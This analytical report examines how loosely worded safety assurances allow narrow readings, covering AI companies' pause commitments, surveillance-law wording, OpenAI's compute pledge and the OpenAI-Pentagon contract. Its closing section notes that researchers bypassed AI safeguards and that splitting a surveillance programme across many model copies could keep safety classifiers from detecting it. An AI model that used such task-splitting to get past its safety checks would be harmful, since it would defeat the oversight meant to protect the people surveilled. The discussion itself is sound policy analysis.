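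If Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

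Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are about to develop highly capable models, and only one of the rivals has strong safety measures. Neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies, because it has no clear lead and one competitor is careless. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but this leaves the decision to its judgement.

The earlier policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. The larger change is to what Anthropic must do when it lacks evidence about its rivals. The old policy required it to put its safeguards in place unless it could point to a less careful competitor, while the new one lets it continue unless it has clear evidence of its own lead or strong evidence that all its competitors are careful. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation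 applies.

Both commitments also depend on the definition of "highly capable". A model meets it if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automated research has led to a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, meaning roughly twice the normal rate. In July, Anthropic specified that a constant or slowing rate would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. For example, if AI doubled the pace of research while a chip shortage halved it, the overall pace would stay the same and the model would not meet this part of the definition.

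Anthropic explains that it wants to identify when AI progress becomes self-reinforcing, and that a steady pace may simply continue. This is plausible, but the revision also affects when the company would have to delay, and a reader who checked only the section on delays would miss the change.

Anthropic added a check on its use of comparisons with competitors. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve its published risk reports. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

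Anthropic's main reason for the change is that one developer can't control the risk alone. It argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company has largely given up on hard commitments, but thinks withdrawing them openly is more honest than quietly breaking them later.

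OpenAI's April 2025 framework, still current in the index, retains the commitment to halt development at its highest capability level, so "voided" is too strong a word for it. But the Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI can adjust its safeguards in light of the risks that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI may do this only if the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, it publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than those of the other companies.

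These conditions limit when OpenAI can weaken its safeguards, but still leave it room to do so. If a rival's model already helps people carry out a certain attack, OpenAI could argue that weaker safeguards on its own model would add nothing to the overall risk. OpenAI's leadership can also reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that assesses safeguards, although a board committee oversees these decisions.

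One reviewer for the index judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. According to the institute's summary of version 3.1, from April 2026, the company releases a model externally only after the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. This condition applies to release, so a company could meet it while continuing to develop a more dangerous model. Stelling and colleagues note that in version 3.0 the company said it assesses risk "holistically" and balances "safety with innovation", but didn't specify a method for doing so.

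SaferAI found that Meta's earlier framework clearly committed the company to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for models that would "uniquely enable" a threat. Meta's April 2026 framework sets a lower bar. According to the institute's summary, a model now reaches the most serious level if continuing to develop it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic threat scenario. But the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. The index describes the overall result as backsliding on pause commitments, which fits the executives' discretion better than the lower bar.

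Anthropic and OpenAI have said they support having the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. The institute points out that the pause they describe would require several well-resourced companies in different countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on verifiable terms. None of the companies has promised to stop first. The statements also don't specify what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide, so a company could endorse a pause indefinitely without ever having to stop.

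### Whether firm wording predicts fulfilment

The available data cannot show whether companies keep firmly worded promises more often than loosely worded ones. In the White House audit, companies that had signed essentially the same text scored from 13% to 83.3%, so wording can't explain the difference. The earliest signatories and the members of the Frontier Model Forum tended to score highest, which may reflect their size, their business or how much they publish.

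Eight companies appear in both studies, counting Google and Google DeepMind as one. Of these, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have the six highest scores in both the audit and the SaferAI ratings. Their SaferAI scores range from 18% to 34%, compared with 16% for Nvidia and 8% for Cohere. This might mean that companies with stronger policies also keep more of their promises.

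But the audit covered conduct up to the end of 2024, and several of the frameworks SaferAI scored date from 2025, so their wording can't have predicted that conduct. The frameworks also contain different promises from the White House commitments, and companies that publish more score higher in both studies. With only eight companies, even a perfect match between the rankings would be weak evidence.

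A larger study would have another problem, because outsiders can detect a broken promise more easily when its wording is precise. Suppose companies make 100 precise promises and 100 vague ones, and break 20 of each. Outsiders might detect 18 of the broken precise promises but only 4 of the broken vague ones. Judging by the public record, companies would then appear to have kept 82% of their precise promises and 96% of their vague ones, although they actually kept 80% of each.

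Anthropic's first year under its policy shows how precise wording can expose a small failure. The policy required safety evaluations every three months, and Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had completed its most recent ones three days late. Nobody could have called them late if the policy had promised only "regular" evaluations. Anthropic also acknowledged that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In the next version of the policy, it extended the interval to six months, saying it wanted to avoid rushed work.

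This example also shows why researchers should record promises when companies make them. A company that expects to miss a deadline can change it beforehand, and a study that compared its conduct only with the current policy would find no breach. Excluding all revised promises would also distort the results, since companies may be most likely to revise the ones that are hard to keep.

A useful study would collect promises of varying firmness, record their exact wording on the day of publication, and follow each one until it fell due or the company changed it. Someone with access to internal records would then check what the company did. The researchers would need to agree in advance on what counts as falling due, because people can dispute this, as they did over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. They would also need to compare promises that were about equally hard to keep. Otherwise, firm wording might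 seem to make companies keep their promises when they had only used it for things they already planned to do.

Outside reviews could eventually provide some of this information. G42 has committed to annual external audits of its compliance, and Anthropic to a third-party review about once a year. Anthropic's reviewers will examine "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so they could check whether the company published a risk report on time, but not whether its judgement of the risk was sound.

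## Past assurances whose wording decided the outcome

Few AI safety promises are old enough for anyone to know how they turned out. Governments and technology companies have given the public older assurances, and in several of them much depended on one or two words. Two of the six examples in the table are American surveillance laws whose limits officials cited to reassure the public. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the government obtain business records, and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the National Security Agency (NSA) collect foreigners' communications.

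| Assurance | Words that mattered | Ordinary reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 215 | Records must be "relevant to an authorized investigation" | The government can get records connected to a particular inquiry | It can get everyone's records, because some may prove useful |
| Section 702 (2008) | The government "may not intentionally target" people in the United States | The NSA will not collect Americans' messages | It will not pick Americans as targets, but may keep their messages to foreign targets |
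| Facebook on WhatsApp (2014) | Unable to establish "reliable automated matching" of accounts | Facebook cannot link the two sets of users | It cannot link them reliably, or cannot do so yet |
| OpenAI on safety research (2023) | "20% of the compute we've secured to date" | A new safety team gets a fifth of OpenAI's computing power | Several teams share a fifth of the July 2023 amount, at any time over four years |
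| Google on weapons (2018) | No weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people | Google's AI will not be part of warfare | Google can sell general-purpose AI to armed forces |
| Technology companies on elections (2024) | "Seeking to appropriately address" deceptive AI content | The companies will remove deceptive fakes | They will try to do whatever they think appropriate |

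The ordinary readings are inferences from how legislators, journalists and critics described these statements, not the results of surveys.

### "Relevant" and "intentionally target"

The Justice Department told the public in a fact sheet that orders for records "cannot be issued unless the information sought is relevant". Most people would consider phone records relevant to an investigation if they had some connection with it, as a suspect's calls do. Months later, in 2006, the department argued that a complete set of phone records was relevant because the NSA needed all of them to search for unknown contacts. Under this reading, the requirement restricted very little. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and usually hears only the government, accepted the argument, and the NSA went on to collect records of calls made by virtually everyone in the country.

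Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the Intelligence Committee, knew about this interpretation but could not reveal it. In *Statement of Senator Wyden On Patriot Act Reauthorization*, Wyden (2011) warned that when Americans found out how their government had secretly interpreted the law, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". In the same day's debate, he described a "significant gap" between what the public thought the law said and what the government secretly claimed it said (Congressional Record, 2011).

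An attentive outsider could have worked out where the gap was. Wyden and Senator Mark Udall had proposed an amendment to Section 215, and *The Changes Wyden/Udall Wanted to Section 215* (2011), a post on the national security blog emptywheel, printed the passage they wanted to replace, which contained the word "relevant". That September, according to Techdirt's *Senators Wyden & Udall To DOJ* (2011), the two senators also objected to officials comparing Section 215 to a grand jury subpoena, an ordinary demand for evidence in a criminal inquiry. They called the comparison "highly misleading" because the government interpreted the two powers differently.

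Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about the programme in June 2013. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled the programme unlawful. According to the law firm Steptoe, the government had conceded that a vast amount of the data was not directly relevant to anything, but argued that it might help the NSA find something in future. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, quotes a federal oversight board that could not identify "a single instance" in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States.

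The government's reading therefore lasted about nine years before an appeals court rejected it. A narrow reading can be wrong and still be useful to a speaker for a long time, as long as whoever decides the question accepts it. The public knew this reading existed because officials had acknowledged secret court opinions on Section 215, as the senators noted in a letter that PolitiFact reproduces, but they could not argue against it without knowing what it was.

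The gap in Section 702 was easier to see. The law forbids the government to "intentionally target" anyone it knows to be in the United States, or an American abroad. But if an American emails a foreign target, the NSA can collect the email "incidentally". The law also requires procedures to minimise the collection and retention of information about Americans, which would be pointless if the NSA never collected any. A reader of the whole law could therefore have seen that the ban on targeting was not a ban on collecting. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) made a similar objection in a lawsuit filed the day the bill became law in 2008.

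In 2011 the secret court also let the NSA search the collected messages using Americans' email addresses and phone numbers. Analysts could not target an American, but they could now look that person up in data gathered from foreign targets. A Washington Post analysis of documents from Snowden, cited by EFF, found that nine out of ten account holders whose communications the NSA had collected were not its intended targets.

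### How journalists and campaigners parsed the denials

Officials made many public denials before and after the leak, and the best-known one was false. In March 2013 James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *ODNI Statements Continue to Mislead the Public* (2013) contrasts his statement with the NSA's database of at least five years of Americans' phone records. Clapper later apologised.

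Other denials were defensible if one knew how officials used their words. Jaffer and Kaufman, two ACLU lawyers, published a lexicon of such words in 2013 and argued that this "vocabulary of misdirection" was as harmful as outright lies. A guide EFF published that August describes several ways to give a misleading answer. Officials could rely on an unusual definition, as when one told The New York Times that searching huge numbers of emails was not "bulk collection" because the NSA did not keep them long enough to analyse later. They could also answer a different question. Asked whether the NSA could read Americans' email without a warrant, they replied that it could not *target* their email without one. Or they could say that something did not happen "under this program", which left open whether it happened under another.

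EFF's glossary of government terms, first published in 2012, before the leak, applies this kind of reading to a single sentence. In a lawsuit over warrantless surveillance, the government denied that the NSA had "indiscriminately collected the content of millions of communications" under the Terrorist Surveillance Program, or TSP. That denial could be true even if the NSA had copied millions of messages into a database and searched them by computer. "TSP" referred to only one part of the surveillance. Under Defense Department rules, officials had not "collected" a message until an employee received it for use and, if it was electronic, a machine had put it into intelligible form. And officials often used "content" to exclude information such as phone numbers and email addresses.

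Readers rarely learn whether a speaker chose such wording on purpose, but Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, later confirmed that he had. In January 2006 he said that the agency's surveillance was not a "driftnet" grabbing "conversations". That May, USA Today reported that the agency was building a database of domestic calls. Hayden then testified that he had "pointedly and consciously downshifted the language" from "communications" to the more specific "conversation".

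Officials kept saying that they did not collect location data under the phone records programme. EFF's 2013 guide also pointed out that they might be collecting it under a different one. That October, the NSA's director told senators that the agency had tested samples of Americans' phone location data in 2010 and 2011. In December, The Washington Post reported that the NSA was gathering nearly five billion location records a day around the world.

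This warning is better evidence for the method than an explanation written after the facts came out, but it is only one example. EFF was also suing the government, so it had reason to look for the worst reading. A reader who distrusts every qualifier will treat careful, honest denials as confessions. It is more useful to ask the official to repeat the denial without the qualifier, because an official who can truthfully say that no programme collects location data has little reason to keep saying "under this program".

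### Facebook tells a regulator what it cannot do

Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, subject to approval by the European Commission, which reviews large mergers. Critics feared that the company would combine its data on users of both services. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017), Facebook stated twice that it would be unable to match accounts on the two services reliably and automatically. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced new terms that allowed it to link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities.

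The Commission, a regulator with legal powers, was able to find out that matching had already been possible in 2014 and that Facebook's staff, unlike the public, knew this. Facebook acknowledged breaking the rules and paid the fine. The case therefore resembles a plain misstatement more than a loophole, although the wording did allow a narrow reading, since "reliable" has no clear threshold and a technical obstacle in 2014 might be gone by 2016.

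In 2014, the Commission also assessed the merger on the assumption that Facebook could match its users' accounts with their WhatsApp accounts. It reached the same conclusion, so the false statement did not change the result. Anyone relying on a safety statement can do the same by asking whether their decision would hold if the statement were false.

### Twenty percent of what?

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. "Compute" means computing power, mainly from specialised chips. The sentence doesn't specify how to calculate the 20%, so the promise is harder to check than it looks.

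Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubled that amount each year. Its yearly totals would be 100, 200, 400 and 800 units, which add up to 1,500 over four years. A fifth of that is 300. If the promise covered 20% of only the first 100 units, in each of the four years, it would come to 80 units, or about 5% of the total. If OpenAI instead spread that 20% over the four years, at 5% a year, it would come to 20 units, or just over 1%.

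The team's own members did not know which version applied. One source told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that nobody ever set a clear measure. The promise could even have meant 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Half a dozen sources told Kahn that the team never got close to 20%, and that executives repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. A 2026 New Yorker investigation, summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

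Five senators had already asked OpenAI about the promise in the summer of 2024. Their letter, which Senator Schatz's office published, refers to "20 percent of its computing resources" and leaves out "secured to date", the words that limited the commitment. OpenAI answered that it was keeping its promise to dedicate 20% to safety research over multiple years, as NDTV reported, and that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company".

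The original announcement partly supports this answer. In it, OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute". However, it promised the computing power for "superintelligence alignment" and described safety work on current products as separate. OpenAI can reasonably argue that other teams' work on superintelligence counts, but counting every kind of safety research is much harder to defend.

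Soon after the announcement, online commentators pointed out the difference between computing power "secured to date" and future computing power, though they disagreed about which one OpenAI meant. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still say that most of the 20% is to come. If a promise can be kept entirely at the end of its term, it is almost impossible to call it broken before then.

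### Google's limits on weapons

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used the company's AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Google added that it was "not developing AI for use in weapons" but would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training and other matters.

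*Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) pointed out, on the day Google published the list, that it was unclear which weapons had injury as their "principal purpose", or whose "internationally accepted norms" would limit surveillance. Google had also kept the right to change its mind. Its 2018 post mentions a "willingness to adapt our approach", and by 2024 its principles page said that the list "may evolve".

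Google removed the list in February 2025. *Responsible AI*, Google's post announcing the new principles, attributed the revision to global competition and the spread of AI. It did not mention that the limits on weapons and surveillance were gone, so readers had to compare the old and new principles to see the change. Fortune (2025) reported it the next day.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", The Next Web reported. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, under the contract, Google's technology is not meant for and "should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons without proper human control. Experts said this wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. OpenAI had already signed a Pentagon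 contract with similarly disputed wording.

Google might have been able to sign this deal under its 2018 list. Gemini is a general-purpose product, so its principal purpose is not injury, but critics could have argued that using it to select targets was a forbidden "implementation". Google avoided that argument by removing the list.

### An accord on AI in elections

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, twenty technology companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They promised to develop tools against such content, assess their models for the risk, and be open with the public about their policies. They made weaker promises about content already on their platforms, saying only that they would be "seeking to detect" it and "seeking to appropriately address" it.

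The accord also covered only audio, video and images, so it did not apply to a chatbot that told people the wrong polling date in writing. The Associated Press pointed out at the time that the companies had not committed to banning or removing deepfakes, which are realistic fakes made with AI.

The feared wave of deceptive fakes mostly did not come. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. This is weak evidence of whether the accord worked, because demand for such fakes may have been low anyway. In 2025 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, reviewed what the signatories had done and criticised the lack of independent checks on their own reports. A company that labelled a few fakes and one that built a large detection system could both truthfully say they had sought to address the problem.

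### A loose promise kept and a firm one broken

Vague wording sometimes works. In July 2012 investors feared that the euro would break up. Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank, said that "within our mandate" the bank was "ready to do whatever it takes to preserve the euro". He named no sum, method or date, and he could easily have cited the mandate as a reason not to act. But in September the bank announced that it could buy struggling countries' bonds without a fixed limit if those countries accepted conditions. Borrowing costs fell, no country left the euro, and the bank never had to buy a bond under the scheme. A precise figure might have worked less well, because investors could have bet on the bank running out of money.

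Firm wording doesn't guarantee that a promise will be kept, either. George H. W. Bush told the 1988 Republican convention, "Read my lips: no new taxes." After winning the presidency, he accepted tax increases in a 1990 budget deal with Congress, which raised the top income tax rate from 28% to 31%. His promise had almost no loopholes, but relying on it would have been a mistake. Anthropic's promise to pause, described earlier, was also fairly firm, but the company openly withdrew it in 2026.

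### What a collection of famous cases cannot show

Once people know how a story ended, they tend to think they could have predicted it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how it ended, giving each a different ending, and asked all the students to judge how likely each possible outcome had been, as if they did not know the ending. Students who had been told an outcome rated it as more likely than students who had not.

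Readers who know the outcome also know which word to look at. "Relevant" now seems an obvious weak point in Section 215, but many other words in the provision could have caused trouble and did not. Warnings dated before the outcome, such as Kelleher's, help with this problem but don't solve it, because people look up the warnings that came true and forget the rest. A fair judgment of a critic would have to count every gap the critic pointed out, including those nobody used.

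The cases are a biased selection. Suppose speakers exploit the gaps in 50 out of 1,000 loosely worded assurances. Journalists write about 40 of those 50 but only 10 of the other 950. Someone who collected the published stories would find that speakers had exploited the gap in 80% of cases, when the true figure is 5%. The six assurances in the table have this problem, so they show how gaps work but not how often anyone uses them. Adding two contrary cases doesn't correct the proportion, because those were also chosen for their outcomes.

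### How political scientists count kept pledges

Researchers who study election pledges avoid much of this bias by starting with the promises instead of the scandals. They list every pledge in a party's manifesto, then check each one after the party's term. A statement counts as a pledge only if it commits the party to an action or outcome and someone could later establish whether it happened. They would count "We will build 50,000 homes" but not "We will stand up for families." They usually classify each pledge as fully fulfilled, partly fulfilled or unfulfilled, and have a second person classify a sample to see whether the results match.

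Parties keep their promises more often than most voters would probably guess, so Bush's famous broken promise is a poor guide to what usually happens to pledges. In *Measuring How Political Parties Keep Their Promises*, Pétry and Collette (2009) reviewed earlier studies and found that parties fulfilled 67% of their promises on average, with wide variation between countries and periods. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017) applied common definitions to more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries. They found that parties that governed alone kept the most pledges, and that a party in a coalition was more likely to fulfil a pledge if it held the post of prime minister or if a partner had promised something similar.

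The 67% figure does not apply to AI companies, which face no elections and can revise their promises at any time. The method would be easier to apply to them, and the audit of the White House commitments already used a similar one, checking every commitment instead of only the notorious failures.

However, coders using this method leave out vague promises because nobody can say whether a party kept them, and many loopholes are in those promises. Other loopholes are in promises that look testable. A coder would probably have accepted OpenAI's 20% pledge because it contains a number and a deadline, then found four years later that nobody agreed on what the number measured. To study AI safety statements, researchers would have to keep the vague ones in the sample and record, at the time of publication, what the audience thought each statement ruled out. They could then count how often a company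 did something its audience thought it had ruled out while still claiming to have kept its word.

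## The OpenAI agreement with the Pentagon, read clause by clause

In early March 2026, lawyers, former officials, campaigners and reporters searched a few paragraphs of a military contract for loopholes. OpenAI had published the paragraphs to show that the US Department of Defense could not use the company's models for mass surveillance of Americans or to direct autonomous weapons. The deal was days old, and there was no sign that anyone had broken it. The critics pointed to particular words, and some described acts those words would allow. This is probably the best-documented search for loopholes in an AI safety statement before any known violation.

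### From the announcement to the amendment

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to prototype military AI tools. The following January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement specialist and associate dean at George Washington University, explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that this effectively meant removing any limits a company had set beyond those in the law.

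Anthropic refused to give up its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*, which draws on reporting by The Atlantic, the Pentagon offered to accept both with qualifiers such as "as appropriate". It later agreed to drop the qualifiers, but still wanted to use Anthropic's AI to analyse bulk data on Americans, such as their movements and card transactions. The talks collapsed on 27 February, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that could stop other government contractors from using its products. A few hours later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that his company had a deal.

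The next day, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, set out three "red lines". They ruled out using the company's models for mass surveillance within the United States, for directing autonomous weapons, or for automating high-stakes decisions, such as "social credit" scores.

The company also published part of the contract, which first allows the department to "use the AI System for all lawful purposes" and then sets limits. The system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Intelligence work involving private information must comply with a list of existing laws and orders, and there must be no "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". In surveillance law, "U.S.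 persons" roughly means citizens and permanent residents.

Critics quickly pointed out that the government can lawfully buy a lot of information about Americans. Altman, who told his staff that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", went back to Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon. On Monday 2 March OpenAI published two more sentences. In the first, the parties agree that, "consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. In the second, the department "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Axios' *Scoop* reported that the two sides had agreed on this language but had not yet formally signed it.

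### Seven phrases with two readings

The ordinary readings in this table are inferences from what OpenAI told the public and how reporters understood it, since nobody surveyed the audience.

| Words in the contract | Ordinary reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| "All lawful purposes" | Normal military work, which excludes mass surveillance | Anything the government considers legal, which includes some mass surveillance |
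| "Unconstrained monitoring" | The Pentagon will not monitor Americans en masse | It will not monitor them without any limits at all |
| "Consistent with applicable laws" | The law forbids domestic surveillance and so does the contract | The contract forbids only what the law already forbids |
| "Intentionally" | The Pentagon will not use the system to watch Americans | It will not set out to watch them, but may analyse data on them that it gathered for another purpose |
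| "Deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" | Nobody will use the system to follow or profile Americans | Nobody will collect data in order to follow them, but searching existing data is allowed |
| "Personal or identifiable information" | Any data about people | Only data that still identifies them |
| "The Department understands" | The Pentagon has promised this | The Pentagon has given its current opinion of the previous sentence |

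The first phrase reassures only readers who believe that mass surveillance is illegal. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, encouraged that belief on X. Asked whether the Pentagon might use the models to analyse commercially available data at scale, she replied that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) calls this false and cites a declassified government report on purchases of such data. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency bought Americans' phone location data without a warrant and told Congress in 2021 that it did not think it needed one.

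Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, made the same point in Nolan's (2026) *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*. He said that agencies may lawfully buy huge amounts of data, and that using AI to analyse it could amount to mass surveillance. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers on Astral Codex Ten, explains why AI makes this old practice more serious. No agency has enough staff to read every text message sent in a month, but a model could read them all and give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score.

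Before the amendment, OpenAI relied on the ban on "unconstrained monitoring". Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* objected that any constraint would arguably make monitoring "constrained". A rule that analysts must record each search might be enough to do so. It also questioned whether data that anyone can buy counts as "private information". An OpenAI spokesperson said the clause meant that the system could not collect or analyse Americans' data in a "bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, replied that a sentence with so many modifiers is "not a complete prohibition".

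The amendment's first sentence begins with "consistent with applicable laws". EFF argued that this offers little comfort, because the government has not taken applicable law to mean "no domestic surveillance". Tillipman noted that the phrase could either limit the ban or reinforce it, but thinks it probably limits the ban, because the agreement as a whole defines its restrictions by reference to laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets.

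OpenAI could reasonably argue that this reading is too narrow and that the parties must have meant the ban to go further than the law. If the ban covered only what was already illegal, it would add nothing to the contract, and courts avoid interpretations that make words useless. The reference to commercially acquired data would be especially odd, since the government considers buying such data lawful.

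The word "intentionally" drew the most criticism. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept, "That's the get out of jail free card right there." EFF and Tillipman raised the same problem. It also arose under Section 702, where the government can call its collection of Americans' data incidental even when it knows in advance that it will gather a lot. The contract's ban also seems not to cover reckless or negligent surveillance.

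*Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) gives an example of a purchase that might fall outside the ban. US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were American, the purchase would have covered nearly a million Americans, and the military could still say it was not intentionally tracking any of them.

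Laperruque, who works on surveillance at the Center for Democracy & Technology, also questioned the words "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring". The government has long argued that surveillance means collecting data, not searching it afterwards for a particular American. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count a model compiling dossiers on private citizens from government and commercial databases as surveillance. He also suggested that "tracking" and "monitoring" might cover only activity that continues over time. On that reading, an analyst could ask a single question about who attended a certain mosque and later booked a flight, and it would not count as either.

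The contract's wording also counts against this reading, because it mentions the "use" of commercial data as well as its "procurement". Laperruque found that encouraging, but didn't think it settled whether searching and sorting are forbidden. Carson's affiliation is also relevant, because he co-founded a super PAC (a political fundraising group) that campaigns for AI safety regulation and is partly funded by Anthropic.

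Critics also asked what "personal or identifiable information" covers. Location records often carry a code number instead of a name, so a seller might call them anonymous. But a phone that is at one house every night and one office every day is easy to link to its owner. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, seemed to recognise this danger in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), where he proposed tracking the use of AI to "de-anonymize" people's data at mass scale as a risk, in the same way as cybersecurity and biological weapons.

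The objection to "the Department understands" is weaker. Carson imagined a government lawyer reasoning that the parties could have written "this limitation prohibits", so the difference must help the government. But a party that has put its interpretation in writing will find it hard to argue later that it meant something else. The phrase would cause more trouble if the department announced that its understanding had changed.

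The objections to "intentionally" and "surveillance" are the strongest of these. For each word, critics could name an act that the agreement might allow but most readers would think it forbids, and the government had already read the word narrowly elsewhere.

### Why an excerpt cannot settle the question

All these arguments concern a few paragraphs of a much longer contract. Another section might define "surveillance" to include or exclude searches of purchased data, which would answer Laperruque's question. The contract might also state which clause prevails when two conflict, and what each side can do about a breach. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work in the Justice Department's National Security Division, told The Intercept that OpenAI could do nothing to clarify the deal "except release the contract".

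Even the type of contract was unclear. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and claim money later. According to Tillipman, much of the reporting suggested that the AI deals were "Other Transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal contracting rules. The parties to such an agreement have only the dispute procedures and termination rights they negotiate. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether OpenAI could enforce its red lines, whatever the published words meant.

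The unpublished text could support either side, but the excerpt is some evidence of what it contains. A company that wants to calm its critics has a strong reason to publish its most reassuring clauses. When people criticized the first excerpt, OpenAI negotiated new language instead of pointing to a stronger clause elsewhere in the contract. It probably had no stronger clause on purchased data, or none it could publish.

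Mulligan had promised a fuller explanation of the terms. On 3 March she told a user on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." A refusal like this can be a sign of a deliberate gap. But there are innocent reasons for keeping parts of a classified military contract secret, and the Pentagon could have objected to publication. These reasons are weaker for a definition of "surveillance", which would reveal little about military operations.

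### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI argued that five protections and existing law, not just the contract's wording, would together keep the Pentagon within the red lines.

The agreement's first protection was that the models would run only in the cloud. OpenAI said a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself (edge deployment), which the agreement did not cover. The guest post on Astral Codex Ten replied that an AI in the cloud could steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot does. Understanding AI considered the immediate danger small, because today's most capable models need too much computing power to fit in a drone and are not designed for accurate real-time targeting. Running in the cloud would not prevent surveillance, since a model can analyse databases there as easily as anywhere else, and OpenAI did not list this restriction among its reasons for ruling surveillance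 out.

OpenAI also said it kept full control of its "safety stack", the technical systems that make a model refuse requests or block forbidden uses. It said it would not supply "guardrails off" models and could run and update classifiers, which are programs that detect forbidden uses. Tillipman thought this control might be the most meaningful protection, because it could stop a misuse as it happened, whereas a lawsuit comes months or years later.

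But the contract allows "all lawful purposes", and the published text doesn't settle whether OpenAI or the Pentagon prevails if the safety stack blocks a lawful request. In a January memo, Hegseth had told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Altman told employees that he hoped the government would work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", and he expected at least one competitor to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

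The safety stack might also fail even if nobody removes it. Transformer cites researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute who found ways to bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. Understanding AI points out that the government could divide a surveillance programme among many copies of a model. One copy might extract names from messages while another sorted locations, and neither would have enough context to detect the surveillance.

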